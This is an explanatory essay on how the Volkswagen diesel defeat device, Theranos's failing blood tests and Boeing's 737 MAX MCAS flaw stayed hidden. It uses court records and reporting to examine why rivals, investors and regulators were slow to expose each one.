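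## Who found Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and why did rivals and investors miss it?

Volkswagen kept its emissions cheating secret for more than nine years, even though anyone could rent one of its cars and measure the exhaust. Rivals, investors and customers could have detected the cheating far more easily than critics could have found the flaw in the Soviet RBMK reactor, whose control rods no outsider could have tested.

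### How the software worked

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The United States sharply tightened its limits on these gases, with full effect from model year 2007. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2017), supervisors realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American buyers. Their engineers instead wrote software to cheat the emissions test, borrowing the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary.

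American regulators certify a car by running it on rollers, called a dynamometer, through a set schedule of speeds. The schedule is published, so Volkswagen's engineers could program the car to recognise it. If the driving matched the schedule, the car switched to "dyno mode" and cleaned its exhaust properly. Otherwise it ran in "street mode" and emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount. American law calls such software a defeat device.

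A road test reveals the cheating because ordinary driving does not follow the official test's schedule. The car runs in street mode, and a portable analyser on the exhaust pipe measures what it emits. Repeating the official test more carefully would not have revealed the cheating, since the car would have passed every time.

Buyers gained from the cheating, while people who had no part in the sale breathed the exhaust. Volkswagen's larger engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, which left more boot space, and meant fewer service visits.

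In September 2015 Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected. German prosecutors count more than nine million, according to dpa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026). About 585,000 of the cars were in the United States.

### What insiders knew

The earliest record of anyone inside Volkswagen recognizing the cheating is an email of 17 May 2006. In it, an engineer warned colleagues that Audi's function was "pure" test-cheating and that they could not use it in the American project as it stood. That autumn, engineers raised their objections with the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a November meeting, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. He left that post the following April, more than eight years before the cheating became public.

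As in the Soviet ministries, someone who could act on the bad news heard it and chose to meet the target rather than follow the rules. The engineers who objected were unwilling to take their objections to anyone but their own managers.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the customers complained. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which the exhaust system could not withstand for long. They used a document to explain this to two senior supervisors, and each supervisor told them to destroy it. Volkswagen responded to the complaints by refining the defeat device. The engineers changed the software so that cars started in street mode, and added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. The company installed the new version during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

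### Three cars and a small budget

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, began the work that exposed Volkswagen's cheating. It wanted real-world figures to support its case for stricter limits in Europe, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. Horiba, a maker of exhaust analysers, first contacted West Virginia University on 15 November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who were on the university's test team. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

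The team tested three cars, which Thiruvengadam (2019) names as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They drove them over five routes in California, through cities, on motorways and up a mountain road, and took the Passat to Washington State and back. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens in its own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these emissions of nitrogen oxides:

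| Car | On the five routes | In CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 40% of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road, where it was about 10 times the limit | Not tested |

The road tests should have been easier than the laboratory test because they began with the engine warm. The laboratory test included a cold start, and a cold engine usually emits more.

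The report did not accuse anyone of cheating. Its summary called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, warned that the findings applied only to those three, and gave a technical reason for some of the Jetta's excess emissions. Thiruvengadam later said luck had played a major part. He also said the ICCT had started the work, the university had investigated, and CARB had "carried the torch".

### Sixteen months of questions

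Until then, official checks on cars in use had missed the cheating too. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, itself tested only a few dozen cars a year, using laboratory procedures that the software could recognise. Once CARB had the road figures, it worked with the EPA to find out why they differed so much from the laboratory results.

Volkswagen employees had learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force. On 28 April its members briefed a supervisor on the fines the company could face for each car if regulators discovered the device. Supervisors decided to keep hiding it while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the gap. They also offered repairs without mentioning the real cause. CARB ran more tests, and its questions became more specific.

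The danger of a hard budget constraint is that the threat of a heavy loss can give managers a reason to hide a failure rather than confess it, as it did at Volkswagen, where the secret was already eight years old.

The regulators finally threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which the company could not sell without a certificate. In August 2015, supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB. At the meeting on 19 August, an employee disobeyed the script and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. On 3 September, a date that CARB (2015) confirms, a supervisor admitted to the defeat device while pretending that he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

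Until Volkswagen's admission in September 2015, a flat denial could work well, as it did for Audi's larger engines. In March 2015 Audi employees assured CARB that these engines did not have the problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. After the admission, CARB used a new screening method to test an Audi and a Volkswagen with the larger engine. The EPA issued a second notice on 2 November. Volkswagen denied the allegation the same day, but Audi conceded it on 19 November.

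### Why rivals kept quiet

A car maker could have repeated the university's tests for less than the price of a television advertisement. A BMW did far better than the two Volkswagens in those tests, but neither BMW nor any other rival is known to have published such a comparison.

Rivals may not have known about the cheating. They also had little to gain from exposing it in the United States, where Volkswagen sold about 84,000 of the affected cars a year, well under one percent of the market. All its competitors would have shared any customers Volkswagen lost, but the accuser alone would have paid for the tests and risked a lawsuit.

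In Europe, where diesels sold in the millions, many rivals had the same weakness. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars. Nearly all the European data came from members of a European Commission group that was already drafting rules for road tests. Specialists therefore knew well before the scandal that laboratory results were a poor predictor of emissions on the road.

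A European rival that published Volkswagen's road emissions would have invited questions about its own. In 2016, Britain's transport department tested 37 popular diesel models, and none met the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The newest cars emitted about six times the limit on average. The department found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's to recognise a test, but many cars reduced their exhaust cleaning in cool weather, which makers said was necessary to protect the engine. After a similar investigation in Germany, manufacturers including Mercedes and Opel agreed to recall about 630,000 cars.

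Suppliers also had reasons to stay silent. Employees of a Berlin engineering company helped write the defeat software, but Volkswagen owned half of that company and was its largest customer. A supplier that seemed independent would therefore have had to expose the firm it depended on.

### What investors did with the report

From May 2014, anyone could read the road test results. To profit from them, an investor had to work out that two of the unnamed cars were Volkswagens, suspect cheating rather than poor technology, and expect a regulator to punish it. Volkswagen's preference shares at times lost almost half their value after the EPA's notice, according to dpa-AFX's *Die offene Milliarden-Frage zur VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026). A short seller with a position of €1 million could have made nearly €500,000 before fees, using results from tests that cost about $69,000.

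There is little sign that investors tried to uncover the cheating. In the statement of facts, no short seller, analyst or shareholder plays a part in the discovery. Volkswagen's preference shares rose above €250 in March 2015, ten months after the university's report. They had fallen by roughly a third by mid-September, but other German car makers' shares also fell heavily that summer as investors worried about demand in China, so the decline is weak evidence that anyone knew about the cheating.

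A short seller would also have had to wait 16 months to profit, and might never have done so if CARB had accepted Volkswagen's explanations. The road figures were public all that time, but the share price collapsed only when a regulator announced that Volkswagen had cheated.

Securities disclosure did not reveal the cheating either, and investors are still suing Volkswagen over its disclosures. In a test case in Braunschweig, they argue that the management board knew from a meeting in November 2007 that the company could not build diesels that met the American rules. Volkswagen denies this and says that it met its duty to inform investors, because until 18 September 2015 it had no concrete reason to think the affair would affect the share price. About 3,400 claimants are waiting for the result, with around €4.3 billion at stake. The court had heard 63 witnesses by September 2025, and in May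 2026, almost eight years after hearings began, dpa-AFX reported that no decision was in sight.

Volkswagen is also less exposed to investors than most listed companies. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes, which makes the case an imperfect test of private ownership.

### The bill

Private plaintiffs are not known to have helped expose the cheating, but they helped make it expensive for Volkswagen. By January 2017 the company had agreed to pay about $11 billion to American customers and a fund to reduce nitrogen oxides. It then agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. By October 2026 the affair had cost Volkswagen about €33 billion by its own count, according to the German market report *VW-Aktie im Minus*. The scandal also hurt sales of other German brands.

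Very little of that came from the managers. A 2021 settlement brought Volkswagen about €288 million, less than one percent of the total, mostly from insurers. Former chief executive Martin Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million and former Audi head Rupert Stadler €4.1 million. In October 2026, in a ruling that is not final, a court in Celle declared the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid because the company had not told them enough about his wealth.

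The criminal cases have moved slowly. Stadler received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million, and that judgment is final (AWP, *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*). In May 2025, after 175 days of hearings (Volksstimme, *Neues Großverfahren im VW-Dieselskandal startet im November*), the Braunschweig regional court convicted four former managers of fraud. Two received prison terms of several years and two suspended sentences. Their appeals were still pending when the fifth and last major trial opened on 24 November 2026, with six defendants and hearings scheduled until December 2028 (dpa-AFX, *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*). The court has suspended Winterkorn's trial because of his health, and he denies criminal responsibility.

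The scandal did create a market for road tests, apparently because lawyers were willing to pay for them once they had seen from Volkswagen's case how much a court might award. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, reports tests of five Jeep and Ram diesels made by Fiat Chrysler. In a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, Fiat Chrysler complained that a plaintiffs' law firm appeared to have commissioned the work. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy over the emissions of those models.

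### The four tests

The failure became public on 18 September 2015, nine years and four months after the engineer's email of May 2006. Exposure of the RBMK's void effect took about as long.

The cheating did serious harm before it was exposed, but that harm is hard to see because no doctor can trace one patient's illness to one make of car. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars in the United States alone had caused about 59 early deaths.

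A non-profit group's study prompted a foreign regulator to investigate Volkswagen until an employee disclosed the cheating. The German authority that approved the company's cars for European roads had not found the software. The explosion at Chernobyl also came to light abroad, when a Swedish power plant detected the radiation.

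## Why did Theranos's investors not find out that its blood tests failed?

Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but Theranos, a blood-testing company in Palo Alto, California, kept its analyser in its own laboratories and showed it to investors only when it chose to. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and ran it with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani from 2009. It raised $945 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion, according to Duffy and Gold (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*.

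### Twelve tests out of two hundred

Theranos claimed that its own small analyser could run practically any test that a conventional laboratory could, using a few drops of blood from a finger. In September 2013 it began selling tests to patients in Walgreens pharmacies, with a menu that grew to more than 200. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, later established how the company ran them. The SEC's *Complaint* (2018) against Holmes and Theranos gives these figures:

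| How Theranos ran the test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| On its own analyser | 12 at most |
| On other makers' machines, modified to take finger-prick samples | 50 to 60 |
| On standard laboratory machines, or at outside laboratories | More than 100 |

The Edison, the analyser that ran the 12 tests, could use only one testing method and process one sample at a time. A newer model, the miniLab, never tested a patient's blood. In July 2013, two months before the launch, Holmes and Balwani asked engineers to modify other makers' machines, which normally need blood from a vein. A separate SEC *Complaint* (2018) alleges that Balwani told laboratory staff to use code names for these machines so that even other employees would not know about them.

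The Edison was also unreliable at the few tests it ran. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, checked the devices with samples whose correct results she already knew. She testified that about one check in four failed, according to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to a petition by Balwani. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, explained that one cause of error was that red blood cells burst more often in finger-prick samples than in blood from a vein, and their contents interfere with the measurement.

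In March 2016 Theranos voided every patient result that the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. The United States (2023) put the number at 50,000 to 60,000 in its brief opposing Holmes's appeal.

Holmes had a strong reason to hide the Edison's flaw. In November 2013 the company had about $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. Disclosing the flaw would probably have put Theranos out of business within two months, so hiding it could hardly leave the company worse off.

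### What investors asked

Potential investors usually met Holmes, watched a demonstration and received a binder of documents. In some demonstrations, a technician pricked the visitor's finger and the device appeared to test the blood, but it was running a "null protocol", a program that tested nothing. Meanwhile, staff tested some of the samples on other makers' machines.

The binder contained three reports with drug companies' logos on them about the technology, but Theranos had written two of them. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logos. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who invested in October 2014, had described the report that he thought came from Pfizer as the most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable. If he had phoned Pfizer, he would have learned that the company had not endorsed it.

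PFM, an investment fund that specialised in health care, tried harder to check the technology. In January 2014 it sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions about what the technology could do, and they replied that it had no limitations. PFM's managing partner also went to a Walgreens for a test, where staff drew blood from his vein instead of pricking his finger. When he asked about this, Holmes and Balwani assured him that a Theranos device had still run the test.

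PFM asked sensible questions but relied on answers from the two people with the most to hide. A better check would have been to test the same person's blood at Theranos and at an established laboratory. Researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York did this with 60 healthy adults in July 2015, and Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as its competitors. They published the comparison the following March, five months after the scandal broke. An investor could have paid for a similar comparison before investing millions, but would have had to keep it secret from Theranos. According to the SEC, when potential investors tried the service, Holmes had staff remove from their orders any tests that Theranos could not do with a finger prick.

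### Directors and retailers

Theranos's board included General James Mattis, who had overseen American military operations in the Middle East until March 2013. Holmes told investors that the army was using her device on the battlefield. Mattis later testified that the army had never done so, and an investor could have learned this at the time by asking him.

Directors could have demanded the laboratory's quality-control records or hired an outside specialist to examine the Edison. They gave up much of their power over Holmes in early 2014, when the board and shareholders approved a new class of shares that gave her more than 99 percent of the votes. The shareholders had only a few days to consider the proposal.

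Walgreens signed its contract in 2010 after Theranos said its analyser could perform about 90 percent of a large laboratory's tests. Johns Hopkins University reviewed the technology using information from Theranos but never validated the device. In 2011 Walgreens executives questioned whether Theranos could operate without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but they were less careful about the machine itself. During a visit in August 2013 they saw Theranos devices on display and believed the devices were testing their blood. At the end of that year Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million fee early.

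Once the service opened, Walgreens had better evidence than any investor. It tracked what share of blood samples staff had to draw from a vein. Theranos kept promising to bring that share below 10 percent, but according to the United States government's brief, it never fell below 40 percent. In August 2014 Walgreens cut its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200. Walgreens did not publish the figures, and Holmes kept showing investors projections based on 900 stores.

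Safeway, a supermarket chain, agreed to a partnership with Theranos in 2010 and had also invested in the company. When Safeway's general counsel asked about a rumour of technical trouble, Holmes and Balwani told him there was none. Safeway and Theranos had stopped talking by August 2014, but that autumn Holmes was still telling investors about the partnership. Both retailers protected themselves by slowing down or withdrawing, and neither warned the public.

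### No shares to sell short

Theranos was a private company, as some leading AI companies are, so its shares did not trade on an exchange. A pathologist who was certain that the tests could not work therefore could not profit by shorting the stock.

Theranos's $9 billion valuation also reflected investors' doubts less than a listed company's share price would have. A private company's valuation is usually the price per share that its latest investors paid, multiplied by its total number of shares. Suppose a company offers shares to twenty investors at a price that values it at $9 billion. If seventeen decline because they think it is nearly worthless and three buy, the valuation is still $9 billion. On an exchange, doubters could sell shares they owned or sell short, which would push the price down.

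Listed companies must also publish audited annual accounts and quarterly reports. A company that sells its shares privately to wealthy investors generally does not have to, although it is still illegal to lie to them. Without published accounts, Theranos could much more easily give different people different figures. In August 2015 Holmes showed one potential investor a figure of $108 million for 2014 revenue. The company had sent the real figure, a little over $100,000, to a firm it had hired to value its shares.

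Anyone who learned after investing that the tests failed had reason to keep quiet, because publicity would destroy the value of their shares, which they could not easily sell. One investor testified that he had no legitimate opportunity to sell once the bad publicity began.

### Threats against employees

Several scientists resigned before the 2013 launch because they did not want unreliable devices to test real patients. Cheung left in April 2014 and Rosendorff that November. Theranos had its employees sign confidentiality agreements and treated its methods as trade secrets. A company with a new device has good reason to protect its chemistry, but an employee can hardly explain why the device fails without saying something about how it works. Theranos could therefore claim that a warning about patient safety was a theft of secrets.

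In the spring of 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, was investigating the company. By May they had identified Cheung, Rosendorff and another former employee, Tyler Shultz, as likely sources. Holmes tried to silence all three by threatening lawsuits, and later admitted that she had been "aggressive". Shultz's family reportedly spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, although Theranos never sued him. A company can therefore impose heavy legal costs on insiders who speak up without having to prove anything in court, and it can do this to all of them at once.

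Since May 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

### How the failure came out

Tyler Shultz was the grandson of George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board. In early 2014 he took his concerns to Holmes and to his grandfather, who believed Holmes. He also wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about proficiency testing, which independently checks a laboratory's accuracy by having it analyse samples. Theranos ran these samples on other makers' machines but ran patients' samples on its own. Like Volkswagen's cars, Theranos's laboratory operated differently during official tests than in normal use. An official replied that the practice Tyler Shultz described would break the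 rules, but his complaint led to no public action.

Doctors outside Theranos began to doubt it. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, pointed out in the medical journal *JAMA* that the company had made its claims in the press rather than in peer-reviewed research. Other doctors saw results that did not fit their patients. One Theranos test wrongly indicated that a woman was miscarrying, and another that a patient had HIV. But every laboratory makes mistakes, so a doctor with one strange result could not tell whether the device was at fault. A pathologist who blogged about his profession told Carreyrou about his doubts.

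Carreyrou could combine what the doctors had noticed with what former employees knew, and publish it. His first article, which appeared on 15 October 2015, reported that Theranos used competitors' machines for at least some of its tests (as summarised in Fortune, 2018). Walgreens learned of this from the press. Until then, press coverage had helped the company. The Journal had carried a flattering article at the launch in 2013, Fortune had put Holmes on its cover in June 2014, and Theranos included both articles in its binders for investors.

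Holmes tried to stop Carreyrou's story. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the Journal, had personally invested in Theranos, but by Carreyrou's account he refused to intervene. An owner more worried about his investment might have blocked the story.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced that month. Unlike journalists, they could enter the laboratory and examine its records. They found that Theranos had continued to report patients' results after failed quality checks, and that the laboratory's deficiencies put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report in January 2016. After Carreyrou's article, Holmes still insisted on live television that the company's own device could run every test, but she could not persuade the inspectors.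 Prosecutors argued that federal rules obliged Theranos to void the Edison's results once the inspectors had found the faults.

### Did the market work?

The market arguably did expose Theranos's failure. Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes that it had no foreseeable use for her device. Schering-Plough, another drug company, was also dissatisfied, and by 2009 Theranos's work for the industry was dwindling. Google Ventures, an investment firm, declined to invest. Its head said after Carreyrou's article that a colleague had gone to Walgreens for a test and come away doubtful. Theranos closed its laboratory in late 2016 and dissolved in 2018, so on this view customers and investors did eventually put an end to the company.

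But those who declined protected only their own money. Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after 2008, yet Theranos raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015 and tested thousands of patients. The doubters had little to gain from publicizing their doubts and risked a lawsuit if they did, as BMW did with Volkswagen. Expertise did not reliably keep investors away either, since PFM knew the health-care industry and still invested. Theranos collapsed after a newspaper and a regulator had exposed the failure, so its collapse is evidence only that markets punish failures once they are known.

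### Convictions and appeals

Theranos and Holmes settled with the SEC in March 2018 without admitting or denying its allegations. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and of defrauding the investors PFM, Mosley and RDV. It acquitted her of the charges concerning patients and could not agree on three other counts. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients. The court sentenced Holmes to 11 years and three months in prison and Balwani to almost 13 years, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

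The appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025 (Nguyen, 2025, *USA v. Holmes*) and refused to rehear the case that December. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has asked President Trump to shorten her sentence, and the request was pending in January 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Theranos Founder Holmes Asks Trump to Commute Prison Sentence*). She may move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

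### The four tests

The failure became public on 15 October 2015. By July 2013, when Holmes and Balwani had engineers modify other makers' machines, they knew that Theranos's own machines could not run the menu of tests. Exposure took about two years and three months from then, or five and a half years from April 2010, when Holmes sent Walgreens the reports with the drug companies' logos. Even the longer period is well short of Volkswagen's nine years and four months, perhaps because a wrong blood test reaches a doctor who may question it, while drivers never see a reading of their exhaust.

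By the time the test failures became public, investors had lost hundreds of millions of dollars and patients had received frightening false results, although nobody has established how many people the errors injured.

Former employees and sceptical doctors told a newspaper about the failure, and federal inspectors then confirmed it. Rupert Murdoch, an investor whose company owned the newspaper, refused to stop the story, and no other investor is known to have come as close to helping expose the failure.

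## Why did two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crash before the flaw was widely understood?

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases the same software had repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing should have been a good place for market discipline to expose a hidden flaw, because its shares, unlike Theranos's, traded on an exchange, and analysts, airlines, pilots' unions and a federal regulator all watched the company closely.

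The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the report's most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

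### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger, more efficient engines further forward and higher on the wings. When the nose was already high, the new engines tended to push it higher still. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down.

MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the fuselage that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not detect a false reading from a broken vane.

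The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed a second signal that the aircraft was manoeuvring sharply, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. It extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the second signal and let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

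Pilots who recognised what was happening could stop MCAS by using two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a faulty second-hand sensor. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. The captain logged several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches. The next morning, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

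### A promise about training

Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to keep quiet about MCAS rather than exposing the flaw. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which it said would use up to 15 percent less fuel. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing then decided to update the 737, which an analyst expected to cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

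Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new model without training in a simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, required simulator training for the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Anything that made the MAX seem different to fly therefore threatened the programme. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved training on a computer, which it expected to take about two hours. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, later talked Lion Air out of giving its pilots simulator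 training.

### Who knew what

| Date | Event | Who outside Boeing knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and calls the result "catastrophic" | Nobody, as far as the records show |
| December 2015 | A Boeing engineer asks whether one failed sensor could mislead MCAS | Nobody, as far as the records show |
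| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS; hours later Boeing asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the stronger version |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers raise false sensor readings and repeated activation | Nobody, as far as the records show |
| November 2016 | Forkner learns that MCAS works at low speed | Nobody, as far as the records show |
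| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a sensor warning does not work on most of its MAX aircraft | The software supplier |
| November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines after the Lion Air crash | Airlines, then the press |
| December 2018 | The FAA estimates how many more aircraft might crash | The FAA |

Some of this was misjudgement. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a false activation quickly, and federal guidance assumes that they respond within four seconds. After strengthening MCAS, the company did not repeat its analysis of sensor failure. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the stronger version, told investigators he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond. When an engineer asked in June 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague made what looks like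 a sincere mistake. He replied that he did not think so, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS might end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

Two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need, according to Boeing's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021). After a simulator session in November 2016, one of them, Forkner, wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators about MCAS. He did not correct the error, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. Forkner's lawyers argued that his message was about a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. Boeing, however, had accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts.

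An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

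The ten-second result is harder to classify. Boeing included it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 and never gave it to the FAA, but no rule required the company to share it.

### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA allows certain Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check on its behalf that designs comply with the rules. In principle, they gave the FAA an independent source inside the company. In 2013, one of them agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. In 2015, another raised the question about a single sensor. At least four knew about the ten-second result, and one agreed to delay fixing the alert. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the test result or the alert.

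Like the Soviet nuclear inspectors, Boeing's authorised representatives answered to the organisation whose designs they were checking. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39 percent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

At least one other employee was alarmed before the first crash. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme by email that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He was worried about rushed production, not MCAS. He testified to Congress in December 2019, after both crashes.

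### Twelve days, then four months

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. The FAA issued an emergency order the next day, warning that a false reading from a single sensor could push the nose down repeatedly. Neither document mentioned MCAS by name, and the FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft of its order. Pilots therefore received instructions without a full explanation, as Soviet reactor operators had after the Leningrad accident.

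But airlines, unlike Soviet power stations, could question their supplier. After they asked about MCAS, Boeing described it to them on 10 November, 12 days after the crash, and newspapers reported it within a few days. That speed counts in favour of having customers who can switch suppliers and a press that can print what they learn.

The MAX kept flying after MCAS became more widely known. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. Even over 45 years, that would average one crash every three years. The FAA let the aircraft stay in service while Boeing worked on new software, and the public did not see the estimate until a congressional hearing a year later. By February 2019, FAA staff had also drafted their first detailed analysis of MCAS, which concluded that Boeing had complied with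 the rules.

In January 2019 Boeing asked the FAA to require only printed reading material as pilot training for the revised MCAS. The FAA warned on 1 March that this might not be enough. Nine days later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. Its crew had switched off power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

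### What the share price showed

Boeing's shares rose between the crashes. They were at $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and reached a record $446.01 on 1 March 2019, according to Schaeffer's Research's *Boeing Stock Retreats from Call-Heavy Strike After 737 Crash* (2019). The FAA's warning about training, which was not public, came the same day.

Boeing's shares fell 11 percent in two days after the second crash (Katz, Jasper and Johnsson, 2019, *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade*). That took them from $422.54 before the crash to about $376. An investor who was certain that the MAX was dangerous and sold the shares short at $383 in early October would have been losing $63 a share by 1 March. The fall after the second crash would have turned that loss into a gain of about $7 a share, before fees.

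Many investors still expected little lasting damage. By the close of the first trading day after the second crash, Boeing's shares had recovered nearly two-thirds of their initial fall (Shivdas, 2019, *Boeing shares, vanguard of the Dow, hit hard after second 737 MAX*). The next day, Business Insider counted 21 analysts who recommended buying and two who recommended selling.

A rising share price is not evidence that a product is safe, because investors can learn that a company kept a dangerous system from pilots and still bid up its shares. This does not necessarily mean that Boeing's investors were careless. A share price reflects expected profits, and in early 2019 it was reasonable to think that a software update would solve Boeing's problem cheaply.

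Other market channels also failed to expose the flaw before the first crash. There is no sign that Airbus knew about it, and Airbus could not have learned of MCAS from the pilots' manual. Passengers and their relatives did not yet have grounds to sue, and Boeing's disclosures to investors did not warn about the sensor.

### What came out after the second crash

Foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China, Indonesia and Ethiopia acted within a day of the second crash, and the European Union, India and Canada soon followed. The FAA, which had repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify a grounding, ordered one on 13 March. The foreign regulators had acted without finding the flaw themselves or waiting for proof, which a regulator can do whether or not anyone stands to profit.

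On 17 March The Seattle Times reported that Boeing's safety analysis had greatly understated how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The newspaper had sent its findings to Boeing and the FAA for comment several days before the Ethiopian crash, so a reporter working with engineers came closer than any investor to warning the public in time.

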